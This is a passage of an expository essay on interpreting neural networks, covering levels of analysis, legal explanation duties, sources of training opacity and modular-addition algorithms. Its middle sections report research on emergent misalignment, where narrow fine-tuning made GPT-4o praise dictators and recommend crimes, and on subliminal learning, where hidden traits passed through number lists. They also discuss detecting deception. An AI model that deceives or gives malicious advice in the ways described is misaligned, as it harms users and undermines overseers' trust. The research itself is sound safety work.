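| *x* = 1, *z* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* = 1.1, *z* = 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
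| *x* = 3, *z* = 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first patient's doctor correctly learns that both symptoms mattered. But for the third patient, who sneezes heavily and has no headache, the explanation's weighted sum predicts a high score, while the system gives zero because it requires both symptoms. Nobody could learn of this requirement from the weighted sum.

Sometimes the useful discovery concerns the training data. Google researchers generated pictures that an image classifier would recognise as dumbbells. The pictures included arms, probably because most of the training photographs of dumbbells showed somebody lifting them. Creel classes this as run transparency. She adds that engineers usually correct such a fault by retraining the network, in this case with pictures of dumbbells on their own, because it is hard to tell which group of units to alter. To do this, they need to know what the network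 has learned to associate with dumbbells, but not the steps by which it recognises one.

### Matching questions to levels

Zednik connects the questions people ask about a system with Marr's levels. His example is a system that learns from earlier applicants' income, age, address and repayments to estimate the risk of lending to a new applicant. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the level of representation and algorithm covers how it does it, and the level of implementation covers where in the system this happens.

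A bank teller who operates the system has to know what to enter and which output to pass on. The developers ask how and where the system turns inputs into an output, because they have to find and change the parameters or representations responsible. A rejected applicant usually wants to know why. An answer about her income and how earlier applicants with similar incomes repaid their loans may serve her better than one about hidden units.

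A person's role doesn't always determine which level of understanding they need. That depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and an inquiry that starts at one level can lead to another. Zednik's list of people with an interest in the system includes examiners, who check that it complies with the law. An examiner might start by asking which facts about applicants affect their scores. If the system appears to use addresses as a substitute for race, the examiner may need probes and interventions to find out whether it does, just as a developer would.

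Two groups of researchers have sorted methods for studying networks by level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* puts the study of the training objective at the computational level, along with comparisons between a model's answers and an ideal standard. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically don't. At the algorithmic level, researchers infer representations and processes from behaviour. When asked directly whether women are bad managers, GPT-4 warned against stereotypes, but when asked to pair words with the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. The implementation level includes circuits, sparse autoencoders and the geometry of representations.

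He and colleagues, by contrast, list the geometry of a population of units among the methods for the algorithmic level, together with probes and attempts to reconstruct the algorithm. Their implementation level covers work such as measuring what single units respond to and finding where a function is located. The two groups therefore put the same kind of analysis on different levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* makes this less surprising by pointing out that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A distance between two activation vectors is a fact about particular units, but it may also show which inputs the network treats as alike. Anyone who asks for an explanation "at the algorithmic level" should therefore also specify what it has to explain.

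He and colleagues also disagree with a relaxed version of pluralism, on which each person can stop at whichever level is convenient. They think a single study may keep to one level, but a full understanding of a neural system needs all three, because findings at one level limit what can be true at the others. Their example from grammar is a model that completes sentences correctly. One study might show that the model can do this, another might show that it finds the subject and then the subject's grammatical number before choosing a verb, and a third might identify which units encode the number. If the third study found no trace of number anywhere in the model, the second would have to be wrong.

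### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often use a model to understand something other than the model itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that a network's opacity often doesn't prevent such understanding, and that the usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

She introduces the idea with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coin stand for two groups of residents, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The result is the same whether someone runs the model on a computer or pushes coins around a checkerboard, so a social scientist can ignore those details. But the model alone shows only how segregation *could* arise. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers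 needed evidence that people move for this reason, and they found some only years later.

Sullivan then compares deep networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or a harmless mole, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. This knowledge links the network's classifications to the disease. A doctor can therefore use the network to understand why a particular mole needs attention, without knowing what each unit does. (The developers trained it mainly on white skin, so this applies only to some patients.)

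The other network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers said this supported a theory that exposure to hormones before birth affects both orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Other research also gave evidence against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network can't explain the origins of sexual orientation, although it is no more opaque than the one for melanoma.

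The comparison shows that evidence about the world makes a large difference when opacity stays the same, but not that opacity makes no difference. One reason to distrust the second network is that it responded to grooming, which is a fact about what it had learned. Sullivan recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, to catch a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Her position therefore requires some knowledge of the properties a network uses. It doesn't require knowledge of the learned algorithm, but only because an outline of the network's workings and evidence about the world are enough to answer the question.

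Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim depends on how much "understanding" demands. If it demands little, they accept the claim but find it weak. If it means being able to explain a phenomenon, they argue that our poor understanding of deep networks limits what we can understand by using them. In the melanoma case, for example, doctors can supply the explanation themselves as long as the network relies on signs they already recognise. If it picked out dangerous moles by a sign nobody knew about, its success would show that there was something to explain, but somebody would still have to identify the sign. Sullivan says that such new patterns would need further investigation, so the two sides are closer on this case than their general claims suggest.

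In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), Kieval responds to a later paper by Sullivan that compares networks with highly simplified models. Kieval points out that people who use such models usually interpret the parts as standing for things in the world. In Sullivan's reading of Schelling's model, for example, a coin stands for a resident and an empty square for a vacant house. People who apply a generic network to scientific data usually just read the output and infer that the world matches it. They have no agreed way to interpret the network's parts as features of what they are studying, so Kieval denies that such a network represents its subject in the way a scientific model does.

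He doesn't think probes and interventions are enough to fill the gap. They may show that a network uses some piece of information, but this mainly explains the network. Scientists may still be unable to use it to reason about the world.

Kieval's alternative is to build existing knowledge into the architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, includes a constraint based on the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 3 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, the first and third can't be more than 7 units apart. He argues that such constraints give scientists some reason to believe the network has learned real structure in proteins, even when they can't read its representations. He accepts that this reason can be overturned. The constraint can rule out impossible shapes, but only a comparison with real proteins can show which possible shape is correct.

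### What the law requires a company to explain

European courts have had to decide what people must be told when a computer makes a decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

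A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

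The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. A person can require the company to explain, concisely and in plain terms, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the company used and how. Sending her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if she had scored 48 and needed 50, the company could tell her that another address would have earned her three more points.

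Disclosing the algorithm is therefore not sufficient, and it isn't necessary if the company can explain the result properly without it. But the explanation has to describe what the system did. If the company says that a different address would have changed the decision, someone may have to examine the algorithm to check that this is true. The judgment allows for this by letting an authority or a court see information that the company claims is a trade secret and decide how much the customer should receive. The customer and the authority can receive different information about the same decision, as a pluralist would recommend.

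### Whether a model will behave safely in new conditions

Suppose an inspector asks whether a model that has passed every test will also behave safely in untested conditions. The court's standard doesn't help much, because it concerns decisions a system has already made. Sullivan's argument doesn't help much either, because the inspector wants to understand the model itself, and Sullivan accepts that black boxes can prevent this.

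Creel comes closer to an answer by arguing that tracing one path through a program can't replace understanding the whole, because the path people can follow might lead straight to an error message. A program can receive infinitely many inputs, so nobody can trace them all. To predict its behaviour, and especially to find the source of unexpected behaviour, people need to understand how its parts work together. An inspector should therefore treat a LIME explanation with the same caution as an attribution graph for a single prompt.

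An account of a model can hold widely without describing the algorithm the model learned. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes a successful prediction from the training objective. Because language models learn to predict text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. It also decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Newer models may count better, but the researchers worked out where to look for GPT-4's failures without examining any activations.

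Deception is harder to predict in this way, because a model that has learned to predict text may or may not deceive its users. He et al. use deception to illustrate questions at all three levels. They ask when a model lies and what would count as success; how it represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how these representations combine to determine the answer; and which parts of the network are responsible. The inspector might detect one deceptive answer by reading these representations, but would need to understand at least the part of the algorithm that produces the intention and acts on it to predict deception in a new situation.

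Pluralism therefore gives the inspector only part of an answer. It helps the inspector match the kind of evidence to a failure that somebody has already thought of, such as miscounting or deception. It gives much less guidance about unforeseen failures, because there is no specific question to match the evidence to. Recovering the algorithm has an advantage here in principle, since an account of the steps can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. But nobody has such an account for a whole language model, so the inspector has to decide which parts to examine first, and that choice again depends on which failures seem likely or would do the most harm.

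## Does knowing the training procedure reveal what was learned?

A developer who has kept the training code, the starting weights, and the data in their original order can rerun the training and get the same network, apart from small rounding differences. In this sense, the training procedure determines everything the network learned. But rerunning it only produces another copy of the weights, and the developer still has to find out what they do. Knowing the procedure helps with interpretation only if people can use it to predict what a network will learn, or at least to explain what they later find in it.

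### Two kinds of opacity with different causes

The terms "training opacity" and "inference opacity" come from Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher. He compares two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. A network has inference opacity when experts can't explain its outputs in the first way, by pointing to features of the input, and training opacity when they can't explain them in the second way, by citing examples from its training data.

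The philosopher Florian Boge had already similarly distinguished how a network changes in response to data from what it has learned. He argued that our ignorance of what a network learned does not reduce to our ignorance of how it learned. If so, even a complete account of training would leave open what the network had learned.

Søgaard's test for the causes of opacity gives some support to this. Critics have blamed five properties of deep networks. Søgaard starts with a model that people can understand, adds one of these properties, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He doesn't start with an opaque network and remove properties one at a time, because if opacity has several causes, removing one might not make the network transparent. In the same way, if a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

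One of his starting models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. The other is Naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies simple frequencies. For instance, if 30 of 40 positive film reviews contain "good", the model's frequency for "good" in positive reviews is 0.75.

| Property added | Inference opacity? | Training opacity? | Søgaard's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No | Nobody can keep a million frequencies in mind, but anyone can calculate a given one from the data |
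| Continuity (values that vary smoothly) | No | No | Naive Bayes already uses continuous values |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Decision trees are already nonlinear, and so are simple tax rules |
| Instrumentality (internal variables with no assigned meaning) | No | No | A tree can use a compound variable, such as volume times density, and stay readable |
| Incrementality (learning from small batches in sequence) | No | Yes | The final values can depend on the order of the examples |

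When a model learns incrementally, the result can depend on the order of the examples, even if the model has only one weight. Suppose the weight *w* starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If they come in the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Someone who has the data but not the order can't tell which final value to expect. A model that averaged the targets would give 0.5 in both cases. Some incremental methods also reach the same result in any order, so Søgaard blames incrementality only where no such guarantee exists.

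He also argues that a network's history makes no difference to its inference opacity. If someone drew random starting weights that happened to match a trained network's weights exactly, the two networks would be identical and therefore equally hard to understand, even though one had never been trained.

The two kinds of opacity have different causes, so removing one does not necessarily remove the other. A network reduced to two weights would be easy to follow, but its weights would not show which examples produced them. Someone with a full record of how a network with millions of weights was trained would still have to interpret those weights.

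The test depends on what we call transparent. Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, but even in the tiny exclusive-or network, the "neither" detector is easy to miss. He has shown that people can follow small models, but many interpretability researchers want more than that.

### Training as a complex system

Søgaard explains training opacity by the order of the data. Stein and Raidl (2026) offer a broader explanation in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They treat training as a dynamical system, like the weather or an animal population. Its state is the current set of weights, the learning algorithm determines the next state, and the data act as the environment. They then look in training for three properties that make natural systems hard to understand.

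One is sensitivity to starting conditions. Their illustration is the logistic map, an equation from population biology:

x_next = 4x(1 − x).

Starting from x = 0.51, ten steps lead to about 0.530. Starting from 0.52, they lead to about 0.996.

For networks, their evidence concerns the probability distribution from which researchers draw the starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned with one distribution but failed to learn with another that differed in a single parameter. In another, the choice of distribution changed the error on test data by up to 12%. These results show that the starting weights affect whether a network learns and how well, but they don't show whether successful networks learn different things.

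Predicting what a network will learn also differs greatly from predicting the weather, because developers know every starting weight, while meteorologists can't measure the atmosphere exactly. According to Stein and Raidl, developers instead lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the general character of a result without doing the full calculation.

The second property is feedback. Each weight changes according to the gradient, which depends on all the current weights, so changing one weight alters the gradient for the others. Stein and Raidl think this may be why nobody has a usable formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of biased designs and results that others can't replicate. However, feedback can't be the whole explanation, because deep linear networks also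 have it and their training has an exact solution.

Finally, training depends on the data and their order. In an early experiment, researchers trained a network to classify shapes, first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its later performance depended on when they made the switch. In another experiment, an invisible change to one training image made a classifier reverse its predictions for 16 of 30 test images, which no one could have foreseen by looking through the training set.

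Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because a learning process without them would be a different process. They are right to be cautious, because their argument gives good reason to think people will never foresee every detail of a training run, but a description can be useful without every detail. In their example of predators and prey, nobody can write an equation for each hunt, yet simple equations describe how the two populations rise and fall. They suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of machine learning. The laws of average loss that Simon and colleagues collected already provide one for some purposes.

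They also deny that people's cognitive limits make training opaque. This denial fits poorly with their idea of pragmatic understanding, which depends on what a scientist can foresee without an exact calculation. A scientist with better theories or a better memory might foresee more.

A coarse law can still leave out what an interpreter wants to know. For example, two models can have the same average loss even though only one gives dangerous advice.

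### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small new dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which Betley's group called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions answers that praised dictators and recommended crimes.

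The group also ran a control that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. A model fine-tuned on that version showed little of the broad misalignment, so the code alone could not have caused it.

Someone who read all 6,000 examples would have seen only bad code. Even knowing that such data can cause misalignment doesn't tell a developer what will happen to a particular model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect reappeared in GPT-4o, with an increase of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, but that only two of 12 models with publicly available weights showed it consistently.

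Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment and looked for an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment. For example, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause broad misalignment.

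They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features that had become most active on a set of test questions and added each one to the original model's activations to see its effect. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

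Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training can make insecure code more probable by strengthening a character who would write it on purpose, which also changes what the model says about other subjects, such as dictators and bank robbery. This would explain why the security course made a difference, since a helpful teacher might write the same code.

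Later experiments support the idea that the relevant representation exists before fine-tuning. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small set of "persona" directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding those directions to a model without fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

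Facts about training are part of this explanation, but they aren't enough. When developers fine-tune a model, the starting weights contain everything it learned before. We can list those weights as part of the training procedure, but somebody has to examine them to discover that they include a toxic persona. Examining the model's internals was most clearly useful when Wang and colleagues mixed good data with bad. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became more active, but the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

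### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

A careful reader might object to bad code, but Alex Cloud and co-authors reported in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data in which readers can find no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning.

Their experiment uses a "teacher" and a "student", both copies of the same model. The researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that refers to the trait and fine-tune the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

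Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, one student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier trained to distinguish lists written by teachers with and without a preference did barely better than chance. But the effect varied widely. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and one of the three models tested showed almost no effect.

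Cloud and his co-authors proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and suppose training moves the teacher a short distance Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. The outputs that the student will imitate then change by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student uses gradient descent to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its first step is

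step = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply the step by Δ:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher reached its new weights by reducing some loss, then a small enough step by the student won't increase that loss either. This holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to what the teacher learned.

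Suppose a model has two weights. Its visible output is p = w₁ + w₂, and its hidden trait is q = w₁. Training moves the teacher's weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so both p and q become 1. A student then takes one training step to match p, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no access to q.

| Student's starting weights | p before | Weights after | p after | q before | q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
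| (0, 0), the same as the teacher's | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both students match the visible output exactly. The one that shares the teacher's starting weights also acquires half of the trait, while the other moves away from it. The data and the learning rule are the same for both students, so we could not have predicted this difference from them.

The theorem covers only one small step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the explanation holds over a full training run. It uses another of Cloud's experiments, in which a network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy the teacher's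 three extra outputs, with only random noise as input.

In 100 repetitions, the students recognised 55% of digits on average, although they had trained on none. Guessing would give 10%. On 78% of the training steps, the change that helped a student copy the extra outputs also pointed slightly in the direction that would improve its digit recognition. With this overlap removed from each step, the students copied the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence for the proposed cause in a small network.

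The theorem explains only part of the effect in language models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small Pythia models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The models differed in their starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. The researchers counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
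|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Original starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not original starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Strictly, the theorem applies only to copies of one model, because only they start fine-tuning with the same weights. This fits the fact that transfer is by far the strongest between copies. But the theorem doesn't explain why some transfer still occurs much more often than chance would predict when the models share neither property.

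The theorem also doesn't specify which traits will transfer, so researchers again had to look inside the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. For each of 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly adding the direction changed the original model's preference. In one model, this effect correlated at 0.75 with how strongly a student later acquired the preference. For four animals, neither adding the direction nor training on the numbers had any effect.

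Researchers still disagree about which features of training matter for the transfer of preferences in language models. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transfer preferences and that only methods that adjust the step size for each weight did. Tang and colleagues got plain gradient descent to transfer them by using a much higher learning rate. Everyone involved had full access to the training code, so the disagreement is an example of training opacity.

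### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can check a language model on every input, so two models that seem to behave alike may differ on an input nobody has tried. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and the researchers can also display each hidden unit's activations as a picture.

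Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the program produced variations by changing the weights of the parents' networks and adding units. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

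In the hidden units of the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The network trained by gradient descent built its skull from irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the output layer. When the researchers varied single weights, the Picbreeder skull opened its mouth or winked, while the other skull became distorted. They call the orderly representations "unified" and "factored", and the disorderly ones "fractured" and "entangled".

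The researchers also looked at other directions in activation space, in case the second network had an equally orderly representation that didn't line up with its units, and made random changes to the weights. The difference between the networks remained. There is also some evidence that this difference affects later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the same pairs of networks and reports in its title that the orderly ones better resist losing old abilities when they learn something new.

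On Picbreeder, a network had descendants only if people liked its variations, which favoured networks in which a small change gave another recognisable picture. Gradient descent rewarded only the match with the target, so a network that drew each half of the skull separately did just as well. The two networks' outputs were indistinguishable, but knowing how each network developed at least helps make sense of how they differ internally.

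The explanation is still uncertain, because Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in several ways at once. It has no fixed target, relies on human taste, and adds units gradually. Kumar and his co-authors decline to blame gradient descent itself, and they describe their networks as a toy example. Their evidence that large models have similar faults is much weaker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. A fractured representation of addition could explain this, but nobody looked inside the model to check.

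Betley's group could change how they presented the code without changing the code itself, and in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora could remove one component of each training step. These changes let them identify which part of the training mattered. Developers can run many such comparisons when they fine-tune a model, but very few when they train a large one from scratch. A model acquires most of its representations during that initial training, including the characters that later fine-tuning may bring out.

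## Do representations determine the algorithm?

The two skull networks had the same output but different representations. Two networks might also have the same representations but use them differently, which would be a problem for anyone trying to interpret a network through its representations. If only one algorithm could do the task with a given set of representations, researchers would not need to look for the algorithm separately.

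Researchers have studied this question most closely in modular addition, the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. Networks trained on this task often represent the numbers as points on a circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies. At least two algorithms can add numbers represented this way.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a 12-hour face. The network represents the number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b as (cos wb, sin wb). The "clock" solution adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates:

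cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The points for 8 and 7 are (−0.50, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.50). The first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the result is (0, 1), the position of 3. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

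An ordinary layer of units can't easily multiply two activations, but an attention layer can, because it multiplies some activations by numbers computed from other activations.

The "pizza" solution avoids multiplication by averaging the two points. By a standard identity, the average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

For 8 and 7, the average is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies inside the circle. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, the average is (0.68, 0.68), on the opposite side of the centre. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the line through these two points and the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

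The network now has to treat opposite points alike, and absolute values do this. If the average is (x, y), the network can compute

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

These are approximately the coordinates of the right answer, cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), each multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For 8 and 7 they are 0 and 0.97, so the result points towards 3 but lies just inside the circle. Every candidate's score shrinks by the same factor, so the right answer's lead over its neighbours does too.

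| Sum | Right answer | Factor in the pizza solution | Lead in the clock solution | Lead in the pizza solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 5 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 9 + 3 | 12 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The points for 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of the points for 10 and 4 is also the centre, although the answer for 10 + 4 is 2. The pizza solution therefore needs more than one circle to distinguish the two sums.

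Researchers usually train networks on a prime number of positions, such as 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite. Two numbers that are 29 apart are nearly opposite, and the factor is only 0.03. If the network also has a second circle on which each step covers twice the angle, the same two numbers are almost next to each other there, and the factor is above 0.99. By adding the scores from several circles, a network can compensate for the pairs that have a small factor on any one circle.

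### Telling the two solutions apart

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are and so can't multiply one by the other. In the two networks they examined most closely, one of each kind, the representations of the numbers lay on circles. They then used several tests to find out what each network did with these representations.

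"The Clock and the Pizza" measured how a small movement of each point would change the score of an answer. The pizza solution uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. In the clock solution, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The average similarity of the two effects (the cosine between the gradients) was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

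The correct answer's score should also depend on the difference a − b in the pizza solution but not in the clock solution. Zhong and his co-authors divided the spread of this score among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. A low ratio means the difference accounts for most of the variation. The ratio was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they isolated one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the resulting scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

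An intervention that removed everything from the number representations except one or more circles gave further support. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the ordinary network got every sum right.

Someone who knew only that both networks represent numbers on circles could not have predicted these errors. But the two solutions share only their starting representations. After the next step, the clock solution has a point on the circle that depends only on a + b, while the pizza solution has a point inside the circle that also depends on a − b, so an interpreter could tell them apart by their representations at this stage. The example shows that the representations at one stage don't determine the algorithm. A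 list of the representations at every stage would come much closer to determining it, although such a list would also be close to a statement of the algorithm itself.

When Zhong and his co-authors mixed the two kinds of attention and raised the share of ordinary attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza solution to the clock solution. Wider networks switched at a higher share, and some networks seemed to combine the two solutions. Many used neither in a recognisable form, since only about 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones had clean circles. The circular arrangement is therefore less universal than *Beyond Neural Collapse* suggests, though *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation for the other shapes. A plot that combines a wave from one circle with a wave from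 another doesn't look like a circle, even if both circles are present.

### One algorithm at a higher level

The same paper argues that the clock and pizza solutions are two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

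A network can narrow down an answer in a similar way. In a network that adds modulo 66, a unit whose activation rises and falls 11 times over the range of numbers responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6. Since 59 is prime, a network that adds modulo 59 has no such exact groups. Each of its units responds to an approximate group of numbers that are close together on that unit's circle. Each circle leaves several plausible answers, but only the correct one is plausible on every circle.

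In Zhong's constant-attention network, one step covers 17/59, 3/59 and 44/59 of a full turn on the three main circles. On any one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994. If we add the scores from all three circles with equal weight and ignore the pizza factor, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94.

An approximate calculation in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* predicts how many circles a network needs to add modulo n. If the network picks m circles at random, and m is greater than the natural logarithm of n, there is at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by more than about 0.16m. For n = 59 the logarithm is 4.1, so five circles would be enough. In trained networks of both kinds, and in plain ones without attention, the number of circles grew roughly as the logarithm of n. When the researchers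 replaced the first-layer units of many networks with simple waves, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings.

This description covers both solutions because it leaves out how a network combines a and b within each circle. It explains why networks need several circles and roughly how many. To predict which sums will fail when an experimenter removes some circles, we also need to know whether the network multiplies or averages. Whether the two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail we expect an algorithm to include.

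Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that training produces the clock solution at all. They looked at the total input to each unit in the first layer after attention. It is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants that differ from unit to unit. If φ = ψ in every unit, then all the units on one circle together carry only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the pizza solution's average, apart from a factor of 2. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the units carry all four coordinates separately. In neither case do they carry the clock solution's cos w(a + b).

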